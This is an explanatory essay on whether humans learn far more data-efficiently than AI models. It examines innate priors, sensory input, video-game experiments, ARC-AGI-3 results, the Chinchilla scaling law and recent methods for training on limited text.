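The ratio is still only a rough guide to efficiency. Li and colleagues wanted to control what their models knew, and 88 billion tokens was the amount of data that passed their filter. A smaller collection might have worked nearly as well, which would lower the ratio. But a model restricted to a fifth-grader's subjects may not understand them as well as a fifth-grader does, in which case the ratio at equal performance would be higher.

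The researchers also tried to push the models beyond the curriculum by using larger models, further training with reinforcement learning, and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples or explanations in its prompt. These methods improved performance on what the curriculum covered, but none meaningfully improved it on other material. The result fits the complaint that models are slow to learn new things. Children move on to sixth-grade work every year, but the experiments did not measure how much teaching they need to do so.

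The quality of the text matters too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public training sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the resulting models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text. With a training budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. These gains are in compute efficiency, so they can't go straight into the formula above, but they show that a token of well-chosen text can be much more useful than a token of poorly chosen text. A raw token count misses this difference. A child's 100 million words of mostly everyday talk may be more or less useful than 100 million words of web pages, depending on what the learner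 is meant to do.

### Learning a new skill

Patel thinks the difference is clearest when a pretrained model has to learn something new. He reports that teaching it each professional skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student may do a textbook problem once or twice. A thousand attempts is 500 times as many as two, and the model also works through far more problems. Through in-context learning, a large model can sometimes copy a new format or follow a new rule after a few examples in its prompt, but only because of the enormous amount of training that came first.

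Human driving raises the same difficulty. Patel writes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He says that this practice plus some 16 years of earlier experience of the physical world is still at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving models. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so if data is measured in hours, his claim implies that the companies used at least 93 million to 930 million hours. He gives no source for the companies' total. If only the 20 hours of practice counted, the ratio would be between about 5 million and 50 million. Counting the teenager's childhood shrinks the gap by a factor of nearly 5,000, far more than the difference between the two ends of the lab's range.

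New drivers and robotaxis don't reach the same level of skill either. People let new drivers on the road although they have more accidents than experienced ones, but would not accept a fleet of robotaxis that drove no better than a new driver. The companies use some of their extra data to handle rare events that a learner never meets in 20 hours of driving.

Robotics gives the lab its most favourable comparison. People can learn within hours to control a robot arm or humanoid robot remotely. Patel says that developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and that their models still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. Asher Spector argues that robots lack data rather than better hardware, because a machine that does useful work under remote human control is already good enough mechanically. His argument is sound about hardware, but the missing piece could just as easily be a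 better learning method as more data, and the lab's whole strategy assumes it is a better method.

If "hours" means 3 hours and "millions" means 3 million hours, the ratio is a million, the top of the lab's range. But an 18-year-old operator has also spent about 105,000 waking hours seeing, reaching and handling things. Including those hours cuts the ratio to about 30. For open-ended work, the ratio is at least 30, because the robots have not yet matched the operator and nobody knows how many more hours they would need.

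## Is it fair to compare a person with an untrained model?

The comparison depends heavily on what counts as training. In the last example, counting the robot operator's childhood cut the ratio from a million to about 30. A new model starts with random parameters, while a newborn has a brain shaped by evolution, and an adult learning to drive or play a video game also has years of experience. A learner's prior is what it assumes or knows before it starts a new task. If people's advantage comes mostly from their priors, they may have a better starting point than AI models but no better way of learning.

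### Evolution as pretraining

Evolution has been selecting brains for hundreds of millions of years, and one could call that pretraining. A fair count of a person's training data would then include their ancestors' experience as well as the words the person has heard.

Patel's reply, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a leading model. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives only about 700 megabytes. The lower figure is closer to the genome's information content, because each of its roughly 3 billion positions holds one of four chemical letters, and a choice among four takes two bits:

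3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes.

A small language model with 8 billion parameters already needs about 12 gigabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and storing one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times what the genome can hold. Any inherited knowledge of language would also have to suit every language, since a child's genes don't depend on which language the parents speak.

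This rules out inherited parameters, but evolution can help a learner in ways that take little space. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, suggested in an interview with Patel that evolution may have given the brain many loss functions, for different regions and stages of development, which together act as a curriculum. Developers usually pretrain a language model with one simple loss. Marblestone compared the brain's loss functions to a lot of Python code, and a program of that kind could fit in the genome.

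If Marblestone is right, evolution explains part of the gap in a way that is encouraging for Flapping Airplanes. A small team might conceivably discover a compact set of learning rules, but if people inherited terabytes of knowledge, the team could replace it only by training on a great deal of data. Even so, compact rules can be very hard to find, and evolution took an enormous number of lifetimes to produce the ones people inherit.

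### Sight, sound and touch

The lab's ratio counts only language, but children also see, hear and touch things. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.15 million gigabytes of visual data, 57 times the size of a text collection of 10 trillion tokens. He assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours.

Samuel Knoche reworked this calculation in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. A person's two eyes also see mostly the same things. The largest openly documented text collections, meanwhile, have grown to about 40 trillion tokens. Knoche concludes that a 12-year-old has still received about 15 times as much information through the eyes as such a collection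 contains.

Patel estimates far fewer, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood with all the senses included. At 100 billion, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have had 300 times as much data as the person. The two estimates differ in how much data they count per second of experience. Patel's 100 billion tokens average about 260 per waking second before age 18. Knoche counts 12 million bits per second, or 3 million tokens at his rate of 4 bits per token of text.

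The lower estimate is probably closer to what a learner can use. The essayist Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that the raw rate is meaningless because most of what people see is predictable. Someone sitting in a room looking at a screen receives millions of bits a second and learns very little from most of them. Knoche acknowledges that his figure still includes this kind of redundancy.

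Blind and deafblind people provide better evidence than either calculation. Patel and Gwern both point out that people who lack a major sense can be as intelligent as anyone else. Gwern adds that they often do worse on language tests but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. According to Patel, deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, so the text comparison makes them look even more efficient.

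How strong this evidence is depends on how much data the other senses supply. Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, believes that sight supplies more than 99 percent of sensory data. If so, a blind child receives less than a sixth as much data as the text collection contains, rather than the 15 times as much that Knoche calculated. Knoche thinks the other senses might supply about as much as sight, which would still leave a blind child with plenty. Either way, a child doesn't need most of the visual data that LeCun counted.

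Sensory experience may still explain why children need so few words. A child who hears "zebra" while looking at a striped animal already knows about animals, stripes and horses, and only has to attach a name. A model trained only on text has to work out all of this from how people use the words. But many leading models also train on images, and Byrnes argues that a fair comparison must count those images as part of the model's training data.

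### What players know about video games

Adults bring a lot of knowledge to a new task, and researchers can test how much it helps by changing the task so that the knowledge no longer applies. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. They changed how the game looked but kept its structure and shortest solution the same. They recruited 120 people online for each version, gave them no instructions, and had each person play only one version.

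| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
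| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks are hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues about objects are masked together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

With every cue masked, people took 11 times as long and explored almost at random. Many gave up, so the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many of those who finished said they could do it only by memorising the game. Turning the screen sideways, so that things fell to one side, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time only to about 3 minutes.

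The players relied on the cues to decide what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. General assumptions mattered more than specific ones such as "keys open doors". Players lost the most time when they could no longer tell which parts of the screen were objects, or assume that things that look alike behave alike. Infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and begin to group similar things at three to five months, but they become good at recognising particular objects only at about 18 to 24 months.

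To check whether the masked games were simply harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning program that seeks out situations it can't yet predict. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Masking the meaning of objects, their location or their uses made no significant difference to the program, which had no such knowledge to begin with. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because the design of its neural network builds in an assumption about visual similarity.

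A separate pair of small games gives a rough idea of how much of the gap these priors explain. People finished the ordinary version in about 3,000 key presses and one with unfamiliar graphics in 6,500. The program needed about 4 million for either, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed in the first version and about 600 times as many in the second. If masking everything slowed people 11-fold in this game too, the ratio would be around 120, but that is a guess because nobody ran the experiment. Even the most confused players still knew that objects fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals, so the remaining gap would still partly reflect prior knowledge, and it may also reflect a better way of learning.

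Priors can also mislead. In another small game, people assumed that a princess was the goal, went straight to her and ended the game without finding hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building the knowledge in

The opposite experiment is to give a machine the knowledge that people have. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a game-playing program called EMPA that starts with general ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals. EMPA assumes that a game has different kinds of objects, that some of them move or chase things, and that something happens when two kinds touch, such as one pushing or destroying the other. It has to discover each game's particular rules.

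EMPA treats every possible set of rules as a hypothesis and compares them using Bayes' rule:

p(rules | observations) ∝ p(observations | rules) × p(rules).

The last term is the prior, the probability of the rules before play begins. Rules that predict what happens on screen become more probable, and EMPA plans its moves by simulating the game under the most probable set. It also explores deliberately, so if the player has never touched a blue square, EMPA plans a way to touch one.

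For games with ten kinds of objects, EMPA can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different sets of rules. A learner could identify the right set with only about 125 yes-or-no questions if each one halved the remaining possibilities, since 2¹²⁵ is roughly 4 × 10³⁷. A good prior saves data by limiting the learner to sensible possibilities. It can also be quite small, so the genome's 750 megabytes leave plenty of room for ideas like EMPA's.

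The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the games and did better than people on about two thirds of them. DDQN, a standard reinforcement learning program without the built-in ideas, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and had not solved the rest after a million.

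These results support the view that priors explain much of the gap on simple games, perhaps a factor of a thousand. But EMPA had two advantages over a person. It received a list of the objects and their positions instead of a picture it had to interpret, and its hypotheses used the same description language as the games. It also learns and plans quite differently from DDQN. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its deliberate exploration with random moves, it failed badly on many games. So prior knowledge was only part of its advantage over DDQN, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary gradient descent would learn as fast if it started with the same knowledge.

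### Learning from a prompt

It is fairer to compare an adult with a pretrained model, because both have prior knowledge. A pretrained model can learn from its prompt without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt gives three made-up words, each followed by its reversed spelling, and then a fourth word alone, a capable model will usually reverse the fourth.

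It does this through attention, the part of a Transformer that lets the processing of one token draw on earlier ones. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and at each layer attention updates the list in roughly this way:

new list = old list + sum of (weight × information from each earlier token).

The model recalculates its attention weights for every prompt, so tokens that help reveal the pattern can strongly influence the answer. Pretraining develops this ability because documents are full of their own conventions. For example, a model will predict page ten better if it draws on page one for how the author uses a symbol.

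The clearest evidence of how fast this kind of learning has become is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come with no rules or stated goal. A player sees a coloured grid, tries actions, and has to work out what they do and how to win. Its makers hoped that it would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn through action, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The scoring method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a baseline from people who were also new to the game:

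level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115 percent.

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. An action is a unit of experience here, so the score comes close to measuring data efficiency on a new task.

The Decoder reported that when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all 135 environments and every leading model scored below 1 percent. Models sometimes finished a level without learning the game, so they could not apply the same rule to the next level. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of its model's difficulty to memory. The standard test software discarded the model's earlier reasoning during play, and the score tripled when OpenAI kept that reasoning and condensed long histories.

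By September the gap on this test had closed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that preserves its reasoning, and 62.7 percent with the standard software, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. R&D World puts the average reduction at 51.7 percent per level. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the software that preserves reasoning, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent with the standard software.

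Astra's method resembles EMPA's. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported a similar result with existing models. They wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what happened in the game, and used it to plan. Researchers had to build ideas about objects and goals into EMPA by hand, whereas these models acquired theirs in training.

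A pretrained model can now learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical person needs. The games are small and wait for the player to move, and a model may do any amount of calculation between actions. That calculation makes the result expensive (the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000), but the result is still a valid test of data efficiency. A larger uncertainty is how many similar puzzles Astra was trained on.

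Even a network with no pretraining can learn something from a small set of puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes how Vakde trained a small Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using about 1,000 puzzles from ARC's first, non-interactive test. The same model scored only 7 percent on the harder second test, and Vakde considers such puzzles incredibly easy for people, so this still falls short of human learning.

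### Skills that last

A model loses what it learns from its prompt when the session ends, unless software saves notes for the next one. To add a lasting skill, developers usually change the model's parameters, which still takes a lot of data. Patel observes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, whereas a pretrained model still needs hundreds of experts. He argues that evolution can't explain this difference, because pretraining should already have made up for whatever people inherit.

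Reinforcement learning is part of the reason, because the model has to succeed occasionally before training can reinforce anything. If it has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce the first success. A student who fails twice can ask what went wrong, read the relevant page and try something else.

Some of this waste may be a choice. Knoche argues that developers have had little reason to be efficient, because more text and more attempts were usually cheaper than better methods. A company that can sell a skill to millions of customers also wants it to be very reliable, so it may buy far more examples than a model needs to be competent. Patel's figures show how much data developers use, which could be well above the minimum. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a good prior is all a model needs, because these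 models have very good priors.

### Knoche and Byrnes on whether the gap is real

Knoche believes most of the apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons. He writes that people "are fine-tuned on driving" after about two decades of pretraining, rather than learning to drive in 30 hours. He accepts that some methods are missing, especially for learning continually from experience, but expects them to look much like existing ones and use more computation.

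His essay presented Byrnes as taking the slow learning of self-driving cars as proof that the brain has a much better algorithm. Byrnes replied that he agrees the usual driving comparison is unfair and was making a different argument. He is confident that an existing general-purpose learning algorithm would not drive as well as a person even if it were given the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, followed by 30 hours of driving. If any algorithm could do this, he says, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He concludes that the brain can do things that no existing algorithm can, even with equal data.

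Knoche answered that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns games quickly by planning with its own model of them, could plausibly learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. He put the probability at about 60 percent. The larger version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer, which would help explain why no company has built it. Byrnes had already rejected the idea that size or cost was the obstacle.

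Neither of them has run the experiment. The absence of such a car supports Byrnes's argument less than it seems to, because companies with millions of hours of recordings have little reason to raise a model like a child. But Knoche concedes a good deal by forecasting two years of continuous driving, or about 17,500 hours. That is less than a fifth of a 16-year-old's total waking experience, but almost 900 times the 20 hours of practice that Patel allows a teenager.

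They also disagree about rehearsal. After a little real play, a program can practise millions of times on a simulated or remembered game, and Knoche considers this a way to become data-efficient. Byrnes thinks the imagined games still matter when comparing programs with people, who must fit both real experience and rehearsal into one lifetime. A robotics company with few recordings would side with Knoche, because rehearsal takes computation but requires no new data.

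Knoche has the better case on the headline ratios. Childhood experience accounts for most of the difference in driving and robot control, and prior knowledge may account for a factor of ten to a thousand in simple video games. Sensory experience probably explains some of the difference in word counts, though blind and deaf people show that it can't explain all of it. Byrnes is more convincing on lasting skills, because a pretrained model still needs far more practice than an educated adult to acquire them. A lab such as Flapping Airplanes could most usefully work on this part of the gap, which the ratio of between 100,000 and 1,000,000 doesn't measure.

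## Could larger models of today's kind close the gap?

The brain has 100 trillion or more synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which is far more than the number of parameters in any reported AI model. Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. The blogger Sean Goedecke writes in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* that the openly released Kimi K3 has just under 3 trillion and uses only about 50 billion of them at a time. Larger models also learn more from each token, so they need less text to reach a given loss. If the brain's data efficiency comes only from its size, AI companies could match it by building larger versions of their current models.

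Counting one synapse as one parameter is crude. Gwern notes that many neuroscience results suggest a synapse is worth thousands of parameters, which would make the brain's lead in parameter count far larger. The exact figure doesn't matter much, because a standard formula gives the saving in training data for a model of any size, even an infinite one.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with

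L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited data. Both shrink as N and D grow, but ever more slowly.

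Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team built to test its conclusions. They use it mainly to decide how to split a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. A model trained with the best split is compute-optimal, which in practice means training it on about 20 tokens per parameter.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 training runs from the coloured points on a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the original ones, which contradicts the Hoffmann team's other results.

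| Constant | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

With the corrected constants, doubling the training text cuts the data term of the predicted loss by about 22 percent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that its advice on dividing computation between model size and training data still held.

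### What an infinitely large model would save

Patel uses the formula to argue that size can't explain human data efficiency. He starts with a compute-optimal model and calculates how much less text it would need if it had unlimited parameters.

Computation is proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can make a model 1 percent larger only by training it on about 1 percent less text. At the best division, this swap neither helps nor hurts. A 1 percent change in N changes the size term by about a percent of its value, and a 1 percent change in D changes the data term by about b percent, so

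a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together come to

L − E = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.

With infinitely many parameters, the size term vanishes. The model can then reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, for which the data term alone is as large as both terms were before:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.

Rearranging gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

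The original constants give 1.840^3.51, or about 8.5. The corrected ones give 2.052^2.73, or about 7.1. Patel rounds the answer to 10.

The reduction in data is small because size and data contribute about equally to the loss of a compute-optimal model. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can roughly double without raising the loss. The data term falls roughly with the cube root of the amount of text, so the model needs about one-eighth as much text. The corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to match it.

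A model the size of the brain would save less data. By the same formula, going from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion would cut the data a compute-optimal model needs about fourfold. Even the full 7.1-fold saving would only reduce 30 trillion training tokens to 4.2 trillion, which is 21,000 times the 200 million that Patel assumes for a person. Patel adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result, and they would have to be very different to do so. If a and b are equal, the data needed falls by a factor of 2^(1/b), which reaches 100,000 only when b is about 0.06, a sixth of the corrected value.

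However, many real models are not compute-optimal. Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. The smallest K2-Horizon model has about a billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. If the corrected formula applies to it, an infinitely large model could match its loss with about 14 billion tokens, or about 350 times fewer. So some of the data used to train today's models makes up for their small size, and developers could use less of it by adding parameters. The saving is largest for the smallest models, and even a factor of 350 is far short of the 100,000 needed to close the gap.

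Patel also assumes that size and data affect the loss independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, found that they interact: raising both together lowers the loss more than the separate terms predict. Their formula is

L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E,

where k was between 0.31 and 0.45 in their main experiments. The derivation still works, because two models have the same loss whenever the sum inside the brackets is the same, whatever k is. The constants they fitted to their two full sets of training runs give savings of 7.7 and 2.7, so the interaction does not rescue the idea that size is enough.

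The least reliable step is extrapolating to an infinitely large model. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their main fit because the formula described them badly. Among these runs, some of the larger models had losses up to 70 percent higher than others trained with similar computation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions become less accurate the further they go beyond the runs used to fit it. An enormous model trained on little text in the standard way might therefore save less data than the formula predicts, or do worse than a smaller one.

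Loss is also an awkward measure for comparing models with people. Gwern points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than a person can, although people are far more capable at almost everything else. If he is right, the human advantage lies in abilities that loss measures poorly, and a sevenfold saving at equal loss can't be compared directly with a 100,000-fold advantage in learning skills. Still, nothing in the formula suggests that size alone would bring an improvement that large.

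Gwern's main reply is that earlier scaling-law measurements don't apply to a very different way of training, and the logic is sound. Hoffmann's formula describes results from one family of models trained with fairly standard settings and plenty of fresh text. The researchers were trying to save computation, and a method designed to save data could scale differently. Several groups have since measured how well such methods work.

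### Getting more from the same text

The simplest change is to train on the same text for more than one complete pass, or epoch. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training for up to about four epochs lowers the loss almost as much as using new text for every pass. A developer with 1 trillion tokens can therefore get nearly the result of training on 4 trillion, using four times the computation of a single pass.

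Further repetition helps less, and eventually the model overfits, memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting text it has not seen. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for ways around this. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With standard settings, the largest model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even after the researchers chose the best number of epochs for each.

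Their first remedy was stronger weight decay, a setting that makes every parameter shrink slightly towards zero at each training step:

new value = old value − (step size × slope) − (step size × weight decay × old value).

A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero, so the model finds it harder to store the quirks of individual passages. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. With weight decay, step size and the number of epochs all tuned, every increase in size lowered the loss. The results followed

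loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters.

This formula predicts a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model and a loss within 0.04 of that for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. With so little text, making the model larger would therefore barely reduce its loss, even though it is tiny by current standards.

Kim and colleagues got further with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. This may work because each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the data, and different models learn different ones. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Large ensembles worked best when their members trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than is best for a single model, so that each member overfit somewhat more.

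The researchers converted these losses into data savings by measuring how much the standard recipe improved as its training data grew from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. They then estimated how much text it would need to match each new result.

| Recipe | Estimated best loss | Data saving at that limit | Largest saving without extrapolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× | 1× |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× | 2.09× (one 1.4-billion-parameter model) |
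| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17× | 3.75× (five 1.4-billion-parameter models) |

The standard recipe in this comparison already used large models and repeated text, so these savings are in addition to what those methods provide. The savings stayed about the same up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves predict they would persist beyond that. Nobody knows whether the prediction holds for trillions of tokens.

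Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every request. The team reduced this compute through distillation. They had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. Even text from a single 300-million-parameter model could be used to train a better model of the same size, as long as the new model also trained on the original text.

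The study's largest reduction in training data, 17.5-fold, came from teaching more mathematics to a model that Meta had already pretrained. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent across three maths tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one copy trained on the full 73 billion. Part of this gain came from ordinary tuning. Updating the model after smaller batches raised the score of a single copy trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, but the model trained on 73 billion kept the original batch size. It might have scored higher with the same tuning, which would have made the reduction smaller.

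Stronger weight decay may also help with the problem of lasting skills. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then trained them on 12 further tasks. Values above the usual 0.1 generally gave better results after this further training, in one case even though the higher value had made the pretrained model slightly worse at predicting text. Developers who choose their settings by pretraining loss may therefore make their models harder to teach. The study did not measure how many examples the better settings would save.

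### What later experiments added

Several groups extended this work in 2026. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* compared ordinary language models, which predict the next token, with diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models learn more from limited text. With 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay, the diffusion model did have the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With stronger weight decay, its loss fell to 3.48, but the ordinary model's fell further, to 3.42. Anyone who claims that a new design is more data-efficient, including Flapping Airplanes, should therefore compare it with a carefully tuned version of the old one.

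Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, studied how to use increasing computation on a fixed 100 million tokens. They used a version of the Chinchilla formula with an added penalty for overfitting that grows with model size and the number of epochs. With the settings of an earlier recipe, the loss stopped improving at about 10¹⁹ operations and then got worse. Their own rule raises weight decay by about 32 percent each time the model doubles in size and by 58 percent each time the number of epochs doubles. Combining this rule with ensembles lowered the loss to below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations, compared with the earlier recipe's best of 3.35.

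The largest measured saving for models trained from scratch comes from *q0*, by Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens for a combined total of up to 960 epochs. The learning rate, the step size in gradient descent, repeatedly rose to a high value and fell, while weight decay moved in the opposite direction. They saved a copy of the model at the end of each two-epoch cycle. After a few cycles, each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before it. They then used a small set of unseen text to decide how much weight to give each copy in the ensemble.

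The new method was 12.9 times as data-efficient as the baseline of a public contest for training on limited data when measured by loss, and 16 times when measured by average accuracy on three tests. A plain ensemble of eight models had already been about 10 times as data-efficient by loss. The new method reached 12 times with the same 256 epochs, and nearly quadrupling the epochs to 960 raised that only to 12.9.

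These savings take a lot of computation. The models processed 96 billion tokens over 960 epochs. That is about 74 times the 1.29 billion tokens a model of the same size would process in one pass through 12.9 times as much text.

A 16-fold saving is useful, but the lab's lower estimate of the human advantage is about 6,000 times larger, and the thousandfold gain that Asher Spector is looking for is about 60 times larger. Multiplying the 16-fold saving by the sevenfold saving from infinite size would give only about 110, and even that would count some of the same improvement twice, since these models already have 18 parameters per token.

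The comparison with people is unusually direct because 100 million tokens is less language than many children hear by age 13. After 960 epochs, the ensemble answered 49 percent of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science. The test is not entirely fair to the model, since children also learn science from teachers and from the world, not just from words. Still, the best current method for learning more from that amount of text leaves a model well short of what a schoolchild can do.

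### Gwern's catapulting proposal

Gwern thinks experiments like these point in the right direction but stop far too early. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, published in June 2026 though much of it discusses the models of 2024, he proposes training a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words. He would make the text as varied as possible, remove duplicates, and repeatedly swing the learning rate between high and low values. He expects such a model to generalize about as broadly as people do.

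His starting point is an effect called grokking. Researchers found that small neural networks trained on simple arithmetic problems first memorise the answers, making no mistakes on the training problems but failing on new ones. If training continues long after this, a network sometimes begins to solve new problems too, because it has learned a general method. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's parameters, makes this more likely. Memorising many separate answers requires large, precise parameters, while a general method can work with smaller ones.

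Gwern believes that ordinary training leaves language models stuck at a similar early stage. Gradient descent takes them to the nearest solution that predicts the text well, which is largely a collection of memorised facts and statistical shortcuts. A more general solution may have such different parameter values that small steps would take too long to reach it. A high learning rate would push the model out of the first solution, and a low one would then let it settle into another. Over many cycles of high and low rates, the model should end up in solutions that are harder to leave because they are simpler and more general.

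In this account, a very large model helps because its vast number of spare parameters gives it more smooth paths from one solution to another. Keeping the data small also helps, because a model that has to memorise ever more facts has less room to develop a general method. Companies now do nearly the opposite, training much smaller models on as much good text as they can find.

Under the proposal, the model's training loss would jump in each cycle and then fall to a new low, while its performance on unseen problems would barely change for a long time. Several abilities would then appear together, fairly suddenly. The finished model would remember little of its training text and might score worse than today's models on tests of factual knowledge. But it would do better on hard, unfamiliar problems and would resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Gwern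 compares this to people, who forget most of their childhood and develop in stages.

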